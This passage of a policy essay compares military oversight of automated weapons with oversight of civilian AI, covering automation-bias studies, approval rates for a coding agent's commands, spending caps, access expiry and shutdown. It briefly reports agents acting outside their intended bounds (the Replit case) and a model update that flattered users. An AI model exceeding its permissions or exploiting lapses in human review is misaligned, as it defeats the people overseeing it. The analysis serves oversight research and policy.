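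Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces could overtake industry in managing AI because they control their users through testing, doctrine and training. Sometimes they teach users not to intervene. The F/A-18 flight manual, for example, tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but watch closely during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the climbing angle better than a pilot would.

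### The user, the employee and the provider's staff

For general-purpose AI, the operator's job is split among people who may never meet.

| Overseer | Can see | Usually knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon operator | The targets on the display and the unit's orders | The system's modes and known faults | One engagement, and often the whole weapon |
| User | Their own conversation and their own life | What they need and what they did with the answer | Their own use |
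| Deployer's employee | The output and the file of the person it concerns | The job and the employer's rules | One decision, if the employer tolerates disagreement |
| Provider's staff | Test results, usage statistics and samples of conversations | How the company trained the model and where it tends to fail | A release, a feature or an account |

Only the user knows whether she has taken her tablets, eaten today or already sent a letter. She would be the best overseer of a chatbot if she could also judge its answers, but many users cannot. Some are children. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, 72% said they had tried an AI companion. Others are in crisis, including the people whose conversations OpenAI found to contain signs of suicidal planning. If a chatbot tells a man in a manic episode that his plan is brilliant, he would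 need to notice the flattery using the judgement that his illness has impaired.

A deployer's employee has a defined task and an employer who can arrange training. But an employee's doubts are useful only if the organisation takes them seriously. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 people who ran its branches. Despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault, the Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves.

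The provider's staff know the most about the model, but nothing guarantees that they will pass on what they know. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the nose down without a pilot's command, and explained it poorly to pilots. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Airline pilots are among the most thoroughly trained civilian operators, but their training could not cover what Boeing had left out.

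Driver assistance is the nearest thing to an experiment in giving a dangerous automated machine to the public. Owners often get new functions with a new car or through an overnight update, without taking an exam. In 2016 Tesla's then president wrote that while testing the company's Autopilot he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in calls and email. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added warnings by software update, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the recall required no training and that owners could easily ignore the instructions. These drivers at least needed a licence, which chatbot users do not.

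### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

The crews behaved much as the army had trained them to. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said it relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to react fast and trust the system. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and a person approved engaging a track that the software had misidentified.

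The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships and can also fire without human input, but the navy organised the work differently. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is running autonomously. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, so they learned to doubt their instruments.

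Trained operators can misread correct information. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing.

The contrast between the army and the navy is instructive but weaker evidence than it seems. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. Patriot also operated in a much more crowded sky. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body that reviewed the incidents, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Even a tiny rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone in those conditions. The board blamed a series of human and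 machine failures, including problems with the displays and software.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot cases, puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. An earlier Patriot failure illustrates the problem. In February 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long. More drills would not have told the crew about a fault that only the specialists understood.

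The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation generalises the point in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It holds that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, and wants a certification step before the Pentagon awards a contract. That claim is probably too strong, since the army and the navy ran similar automation in very different ways. But if the display misleads or the software fails silently, operators can only work with what they see. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it had taught them to act quickly, when the friendly-fire cases required them to question what the system showed them.

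### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. Citing six intelligence officers, they reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

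The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to accept.

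Outsiders cannot determine what the reviewers did, but better training would have changed little either way. A reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man will catch the machine's mistake when it picks a woman, but will miss every man it wrongly picks. And if commanders had lowered the certainty they required, even a careful analyst applying the rule correctly would have approved doubtful targets.

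### The aircraft experiments

The largest experiment on military automation bias used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their wings and tails and practised five times with feedback. They then played ten rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice attributed to "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", with a note on how much testing the adviser had undergone, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

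Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If this comparison holds, a short awareness course could make people more gullible by moving them from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

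The finding is plausible, but the evidence at the expert end is thin because only 25 people in the survey answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The curve also includes every change of answer, even sensible changes towards correct advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

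Those shares appear to include rounds with correct advice. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the figures were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public barely took that into account. Good training ought to make trust depend on evidence in this way.

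But the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, when guessing would get about 50%. Anyone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has less reason to defer to advice that it is not. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Other differences could matter too. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used chatbots, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

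The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public (45.1%), and concludes that training may remedy excessive trust but not excessive distrust. The number of rounds casts doubt on this conclusion. The design would produce about 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524, easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the reported total is 516. So the total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why the rejection rate is close to half, and it would leave open whether cadets distrusted the AI too much.

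### Approving what an agent asks to do

Software developers now do a version of the operator's job every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposals for a whole plan.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, a software check, blocked 937 of the same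 commands, or 89%.

The testers refused only six commands that the software let through. Adding a person to review every command alongside the software would have stopped 943 commands in total, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human approval of each step was nearly useless here, even as a backup to the software.

Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers from August 2026, and it benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without stopping. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. In the company's data on real use, among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users who chose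 auto mode may have differed from the rest. Many developers had already stopped using approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them.

The higher rejection rate for plans is more hopeful. Users may reject a plan because they dislike its style, so the 39% rate doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that people engage when they have something to decide, and a regulator might get more oversight from requiring one approval of an agent's plan than from requiring fifty approvals of its commands.

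A trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the doctors who received sound advice scored 85%. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from lowering the doctors' scores.

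A study of hiring found a similar pattern. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without help from a simulated AI. With no AI or an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Most of them were presumably trying to be fair, and many companies would offer reviewers like these as their human oversight.

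### Why the numbers do not add up to one answer

Cadets accepted a machine's error about 8% of the time and software testers 86%, but these results don't show that soldiers are better at oversight, because the tasks differed even more than the people did.

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and they knew that the adviser might be wrong. The testers faced a single bad command among dozens of harmless ones, and their only task was to object. Rarity alone makes people worse at finding things. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

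Time pressure also differed. The Patriot crews had to act within seconds, and the cadets had ten seconds at most. Nobody was hurrying the software testers, who failed because of repetition. More time would help a crew that cannot finish its checks but would do little for someone who has stopped reading the requests.

A Patriot crew that holds fire may let a missile through and die with the people it was defending. That risk makes trusting the machine more reasonable than it looks afterwards, when everybody knows the track was a friendly aircraft. A tester who refused a harmless command lost perhaps a few seconds, yet 86% of testers approved the dangerous one.

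The biggest difference is in who a mistake harms. A developer who approves a bad command may lose her own files, which gives her a reason to check it. A recruiter's mistake harms an applicant who will probably never learn of it, and a targeting officer's mistake may kill the people it harms. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice on medication harms herself, so she has a strong motive to check the advice but often lacks the knowledge. Training might help her, while the recruiter mainly needs an employer who tracks mistakes that harm applicants.

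For these reasons, a regulator should not base a rule for one setting on an error rate measured in another. The military experiments most closely resemble the work of a deployer's employee who judges separate cases with clear right answers. The Claude Code study is relevant to agents. None of these studies covers a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night, and experiments on spotting aircraft cannot test that situation.

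### Access for vetted users

Civilian AI has something like the authorised operator. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

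Older rules for dangerous products follow the same logic. In the European Union, only people with a training certificate may buy pesticides authorised for professional use, while anyone can buy milder garden products. Amateurs therefore do not have to master the dangerous products, and the group that needs training is small enough to examine.

However, vetting is not the same as training. A company that checks a customer's identity and employer learns whether the customer is likely to attack someone, but not whether they will notice when the model makes a mistake or goes beyond its instructions. A respectable security firm can employ people who approve every request. Armed forces check both trustworthiness and competence, through separate background checks and crew certification. Vetting also lets the company choose who may defend themselves with the best tools. A small hospital with one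 overworked technician may need those tools more than a bank does, yet be less likely to get approval.

Open-weight models set the firmest limit on vetted access, because people who run their own copy need no account that a company could vet or close. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, often cheaply. Vetted access therefore protects only while no comparable open-weight model exists. A regulator who relies on it would have to keep measuring how far open models lag, and treat that gap as the time available for fixing vulnerable systems.

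### What to ask of whom

Deployers can adopt a good deal from the military if they copy the parts that worked. Hours of instruction are a poor requirement, since the Patriot crews had plenty. A regulator could instead ask employers to slip known errors into reviewers' work and record how many they catch. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If a recruiter misses 17 of 20 planted errors, the employer knows the review is not working, even if the recruiter has a training certificate. Reviewers would also come across errors more often, which should keep them more alert.

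Employers could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the cadets did. This takes more time and would defeat the purpose of tools meant to save reading. Decisions about refusing credit or shortlisting candidates may justify the extra time, at least in a random share of cases. People who review an AI's output for a living should also know how that system tends to fail, and the provider would have to tell them in writing.

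Providers' staff need to know their systems' faults as well as the Patriot specialists did, and they need a quicker way to act on that knowledge. If they know that a model becomes less reliable in very long conversations, they should fix the fault or end conversations earlier, instead of assuming that nobody will talk to a chatbot for six hours.

None of this can reach the public. A state could in theory require a course before anyone uses a chatbot, but the requirement would shut out people with little schooling or time, and a teenager could get round it with a parent's account. Warnings are easier to provide and worth having, although Tesla's experience suggests that people get used to them. It is fair to ask users to do a few small things, such as reporting a bad answer or limiting their own use, as long as nobody's safety depends on it.

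Product law has long dealt with untrained users. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a product must be safe when used in ways that can reasonably be expected, including by the children and other vulnerable people likely to use it. A toy maker cannot defend a small detachable part by saying that a toddler should have known not to swallow it. Applied to a chatbot, that standard would require the provider to test it on the assumption that the user is 14, or has not slept for three days, and believes every word.

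## Limits, tests and shutdown set before use

Before launching an autonomous weapon, armed forces can limit where it may operate, for how long and against what. They can also test it and arrange a way to switch it off. These measures don't rely on a person judging well at the moment of attack, which makes them attractive for civilian AI, where the person who would have to make that judgment is often untrained or absent.

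### Limits on a weapon before launch

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS details such limits, but it is not binding, and states have two more years to develop an instrument. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out alone. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during the operation. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

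The user of a drone that searches for air defence radars does not know which radar it will attack, but can confine it to one valley for one hour and allow at most three attacks. The user then depends less on predicting what the drone will do and more on facts about the valley, which staff can check beforehand.

Those facts go out of date, so duration matters. Suppose the drone could mistake some civilian trucks for radar vehicles, and there is a 2% chance in any hour that such a truck drives into the valley. With the same weapon in the same valley, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%, over a day.

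The talks weakened some of these limits. Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC objected that the July 2026 draft dropped this restriction. On 3 September the chair also deleted a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The paragraph was the earliest of the limits, because it would have applied before anyone had a weapon to use. A similar gap would be serious for open-weight AI models, since limits on use do not carry over to a downloaded copy.

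According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate interpreted the rule on mission parameters as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself.

The US Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. At the first of two senior reviews, officials examine whether the design can do this and whether it accounts for the risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they want test results under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The early review is worthwhile because a design flaw costs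 less to fix before the weapons are built.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Someone therefore has to decide, long before any attack, how many mistakes are acceptable.

### The last-second override

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, wants the armed forces to make that decision early and openly. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he calls a late human override the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In his example, a report links a threat to a white van, and a soldier or drone later spots one that may be carrying explosives or groceries. The operator has little time and no more information than the software, and may be tired or frightened. Any decision-maker will sometimes attack a harmless van and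 sometimes let a dangerous one through, and reducing one kind of error increases the other.

A hypothetical example shows why Santoro treats the choice of setting as a matter of policy. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 white vans carry explosives. At a sensitive setting, the software flags 18 of the 20, along with 49 harmless vans. At a stricter setting, it flags 12 of the 20 and 5 harmless vans. The stricter setting flags 44 fewer harmless vans but misses six more that carry explosives. Operators cannot settle which result is better through skill at the roadside, and two operators who settled it differently would treat the same van differently.

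Neither setting would justify firing on a flag alone. About 73% of the flagged vans are harmless at the sensitive setting and 29% at the stricter one, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. At most, a flag could justify a closer look, so a rule written in advance needs to include that option as well as attacking the van and ignoring it. Santoro's example leaves out the closer look.

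The usual objection is that nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. Santoro answers that if a case is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, one person under extreme pressure is unlikely to handle it better. This is persuasive if the person has the same information and choices as the software. But a soldier might notice a wedding party, which the software has no category for, behind the van and hold fire. Santoro's ranking of safeguards rests on a good argument, but he gives no data on how often people improve such situations or make them worse.

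Limits on time, area and number avoid much of this dispute because people can set them without predicting specific failures. Someone has to foresee white vans to adjust how software responds to them, but a rule that a drone stops after an hour also contains failures that nobody imagined.

Santoro still wants people to watch weapons in use, but for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks. He is more optimistic about human correction in services such as traffic management, where errors are visible and officials can revisit a decision. But this correction depends on somebody looking, and Anthropic's software testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were shown each one.

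### From drones to AI agents

Most of the limits on weapons have a close counterpart for AI agents but only a weak one for a chatbot that just answers questions.

| Limit on a weapon | For an AI agent | For a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | A list of permitted tools, accounts and recipients | Refusing certain requests |
| Area | One folder, or a test copy of a database | Almost none, since people use answers anywhere |
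| Duration | Access that expires after a set time | A cap on the length of a conversation |
| Number of engagements | Caps on payments, messages and deletions | A cap on messages, whatever they contain |
| No change of mission without a person | No way for the agent to extend its own permissions | Little, since users change the subject at will |
| Deactivation | Cancelling the agent's access | Withdrawing the model from all its users |

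A company might let an agent buy office supplies, with a limit of €500 an order. If the agent malfunctioned and placed an order every minute of an eight-hour day, it could spend 480 × €500, or €240,000. A further cap of €2,000 a week would limit the loss to €2,000 a week, whatever caused the fault. If the company ran 50 such agents, each with its own cap, they could still lose €100,000 a week together, so the cap should apply to the company's whole account.

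The Replit case showed that an instruction alone is not enough to restrain an agent, so the bank has to refuse a prohibited payment, or the database has to reject a prohibited command. In 2026 several developers reported that agents under test had acted outside their intended bounds. Providers should therefore test these barriers by having agents try to get around them.

The American rule that a weapon must stop or ask for input when it reaches its limits would also suit AI agents. If the limits are sensible, an agent will rarely reach them, so the user can take each request as a sign that something unusual is happening.

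Permissions that seem safe separately can be harmful in combination, so a reviewer should assess them together. For example, an agent allowed to read personnel files and fill in web forms can leak everyone's salary. Caps on the number of actions also don't account for how much harm each action can do, and one email to the wrong person can do more damage than a thousand newsletters.

Buyers have the most leverage over these settings before they sign a contract. UNODA lists a March 2026 briefing on military procurement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which described procurement as the stage when requirements for human-machine interaction become specific. A school buying a tutoring app could likewise require, before signing, that pupils' accounts close at ten at night and that the app cannot read their email.

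### Testing a product with no fixed use

A target profile is the set of features that makes a weapon treat something as a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank. Somebody has to decide what the weapon is for before anyone can write a target profile or test the weapon realistically. Engineers can list the terrain, weather, decoys and jamming that an anti-tank drone is likely to meet because they know it will hunt tanks. The AI principles in the American directive require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses, but a general-purpose model has no such defined uses.

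Realistic testing is hard for weapons too, although weapons testers at least know what they are trying to simulate. The ICRC wants tests in realistic and variable environments, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations".

A provider can still test a chatbot against every use that its staff can think of. If 300,000 test conversations produce no harmful reply, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100,000, by the same arithmetic as for sampling real conversations. This applies only to the mix of conversations in the test. If one in 1,000 of them imitates a user in a manic episode, the test contains just 300 such conversations, and finding no harmful replies among them shows only that the rate for such users is below about 1 in 100. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is in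 that state, and each has one conversation a week, up to about 12,000 of them could get a harmful reply every week from a model that produced none in the test.

Testers can make up for the rarity of dangerous situations by testing them far more often than they occur in life. But someone has to think of those situations first, so this testing lacks the advantage of limits that need no foresight. An app with a narrow purpose is easier to test than the model it runs on, so a regulator could reasonably expect more from the maker of a tutoring app, within that app's purpose, than from the company that trained the model.

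The requirement to review a weapon again after changes carries over to general-purpose AI more easily. The December draft calls for a new legal check when a change significantly affects a weapon's expected effects or how it finds and engages targets. The American directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Engineers must also test later software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Some of these requirements can apply even when the weapon itself hasn't changed, for instance when commanders want to send it somewhere new. By that reasoning, a chatbot that gains access to its users' email needs a new review even if the model is the same, and so does a homework app that thousands of adults start to use as a counsellor.

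Diplomats have struggled to define how large a change must be for rules on modifications to apply. The chair said he had adopted "material" throughout the September text because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Stop Killer Robots had wanted "significant" removed from the draft's rule on modifications because it invites permissive readings. "Material" seems no clearer, and the body that made the change will usually be the first to judge its size. OpenAI, for example, could in good faith have described the update that made GPT-4o flatter users as minor.

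A civilian rule could avoid the adjective. Providers would run the same set of tests on every update and fully review any update that reaches more than, say, a million people. They could release urgent security fixes first and review them afterwards. This exception would be narrower than the Pentagon's waiver.

### The ban on effects nobody can anticipate

The strictest rule in the draft forbids the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The draft adds that people must be able to anticipate those effects. The rule depends on the circumstances of each use, so the same drone might be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a town.

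Anticipating a weapon's effects does not require certainty about each strike. Boulanin and colleagues describe the legal standard as "reasonable certainty" about the effects, together with the ability to limit them. The ICRC reads the ban together with a requirement in the July draft that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September Chile's delegate regretted that explainability no longer ranked with the other three, according to the United Nations transcript. The change makes the military text somewhat easier to apply to AI models, because engineers can often measure how reliably a model behaves without being able to explain its behavior.

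If a regulator copied the ban and barred the release of any AI system whose effects its provider could not anticipate and limit, the rule, read literally, would forbid every public chatbot. Nobody can foresee what hundreds of millions of people will ask or how they will use the answers. The rule would also have stopped the search engine and probably the printed encyclopaedia. Some people would welcome this result for the most capable models, but their case deserves its own argument, which the military ban does not supply. When an army holds back an unpredictable drone, it gives up an attack and the civilians below are safer. Withholding a chatbot also deprives people of translation, help with homework and answers they could not get elsewhere.

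A provider can anticipate some effects in aggregate, such as the share of replies that encourage users to stop taking a medicine. The ban would then become a duty to measure and reduce those rates. That would be useful, but it would leave open how much harm is too much, and civilian law has no equivalent of the proportionality test for deciding this.

For agents, the ban works almost as written if it governs what an agent may access. It would then forbid connecting an agent to an account, a file or a machine without knowing the worst that could happen there and limiting it. The company does not have to predict the agent's behaviour, just as the drone's user does not have to know which radar it will attack. Boulanin and colleagues include control of the surroundings among their measures, such as keeping civilians out of an area during an operation. A software firm does something similar when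 its agent works on a copy of a database, with invented customers and no connection to the real one.

The rule would most restrict actions that have effects outside the enclosure. Once an agent has published code or posted a message, the effects depend on what strangers do with it. The firm might let its agent read a broad range of web pages but write only to a short list of places.

### Switching off a service that people rely on

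A 1996 protocol to the same UN convention requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to disable themselves. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An AI agent's access can expire in the same way, for instance every Friday unless somebody renews it, so the agent shuts down if people forget about it.

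A manual switch depends on someone noticing the problem in time. If an agent sends ten emails a second and its owner takes two minutes to see the problem and find the switch, the agent will have sent 1,200 emails. The damage before shutdown is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the delay. For a fast system, a cap set beforehand usually limits the damage more than a quicker manual shutdown.

Stopping can also do damage. If a drone turns back before striking a radar, its commander can usually accept that the radar survives. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a clinic's patient records may leave both the old and the new files incomplete. Its designers need to decide in advance where it can safely stop, and after an emergency stop the owner should be told what remains unfinished.

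Switching off a service does the most harm when it is widely used. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks increased. The interruption was short, the study covered only programmers, and few organisations had built their work around a chatbot by early 2023. A sudden shutdown now would affect far more people, including some who turn to the chatbot in distress at night.

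People may also depend on a weapon staying on, since a Patriot battery that shuts down lets missiles through. But an air defence commander can plan for a gap by moving another battery or sending people to shelters, and usually knows whom the battery protects. A chatbot's provider does not know which users would be in trouble without it.

For a general-purpose service, a regulator should therefore ask for more than an off-switch. The provider could keep the previous version ready and restore it if an update is faulty, instead of closing the service. It could stop an agent from taking actions while leaving conversation running. It could also decide beforehand who may order either step, on what evidence, and how to warn the businesses that depend on the product.

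### What these limits still need from people

Limits set before use transfer to civilian life better than any other part of military control because they depend least on law, command and training. A €2,000 spending cap, for example, works without agreement on what counts as excessive harm, without an officer to enforce it, and for a customer who has never read the manual.

These limits still depend on people. Someone picks the number, usually without seeing the circumstances in which it will matter, and a customer in a hurry can raise it, much as many developers switch off permission requests. The law could require providers to set low limits by default, to let customers raise them only by a deliberate step, and to fix a ceiling for children's accounts.

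A system that stays within its limits can still do harm. The agent with a €2,000 cap can spend all of it on the wrong goods every week. Such harm is easier to miss with a chatbot, because the available limits are on minutes and messages. If a lonely man talks to one for an hour and fifty minutes every night under a two-hour cap, the provider's records show no failure, even if the conversations are harming him.

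## General-purpose models used in military targeting

The US military now uses general-purpose AI in the staff work that leads up to a strike, so the usual assumption in comparisons between weapons and civilian AI, that the two fields use different machines, no longer holds for that work. It is still mostly true of autonomous weapons. Anthropic sold versions of the same model, Claude, to the public and to the US military, and in 2026 two courts had to rule on a dispute over limits the company had set before use.

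### What is confirmed, reported and denied

The firmest evidence comes from two court rulings. In an order of 8 April 2026, appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Neither ruling describes what Claude did in any particular operation.

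American strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. The role of particular models is known only from press reports. NOTUS wrote that Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, but did not explain how.

The number of attacks in a day is weak evidence of how carefully people checked them. A thousand attacks a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff can prepare planned targets months ahead. If each target needed two more hours of an analyst's time on the day of the attack, about 170 people on 12-hour shifts could do the work.

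Early in the war an American strike hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. NOTUS reports that outdated data had apparently labelled the school as a military facility, but nobody has publicly established that a language model contributed to the error. A model that summarised the outdated file would have repeated the mistake, while one that compared the file with recent public maps might have caught it. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they would welcome such automated checks, with a person reviewing the anomalies.

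The Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets autonomously, and says a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The denial is compatible with the reports, since a model that ranks targets for a person to approve is a decision-support system. As a decision-support system, however, the model does not need the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. By one estimate, intelligence work makes up most of targeting, so the software used for most of the process can get less formal scrutiny than the drone that carries out the attack. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS it does not spell out what that judgment would look like.

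### The unpublished targeting manual

The latest public edition of the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual dates from 2018, but the Pentagon updated the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026. Bloomberg reporters read the April edition, which is unreleased but not classified, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The Joint Staff confirmed that the edition has a new chapter covering AI.

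The chapter is a forecast, so it does not contradict the Pentagon's description of what it does now. But it foresees a large change, because people who monitor a machine need a reason to interrupt it, rather than a reason to initiate an attack. Anthropic's software testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, though they only had to refuse them. The manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply any.

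### The limits Anthropic would not drop

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the same kind of clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, keeping those that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

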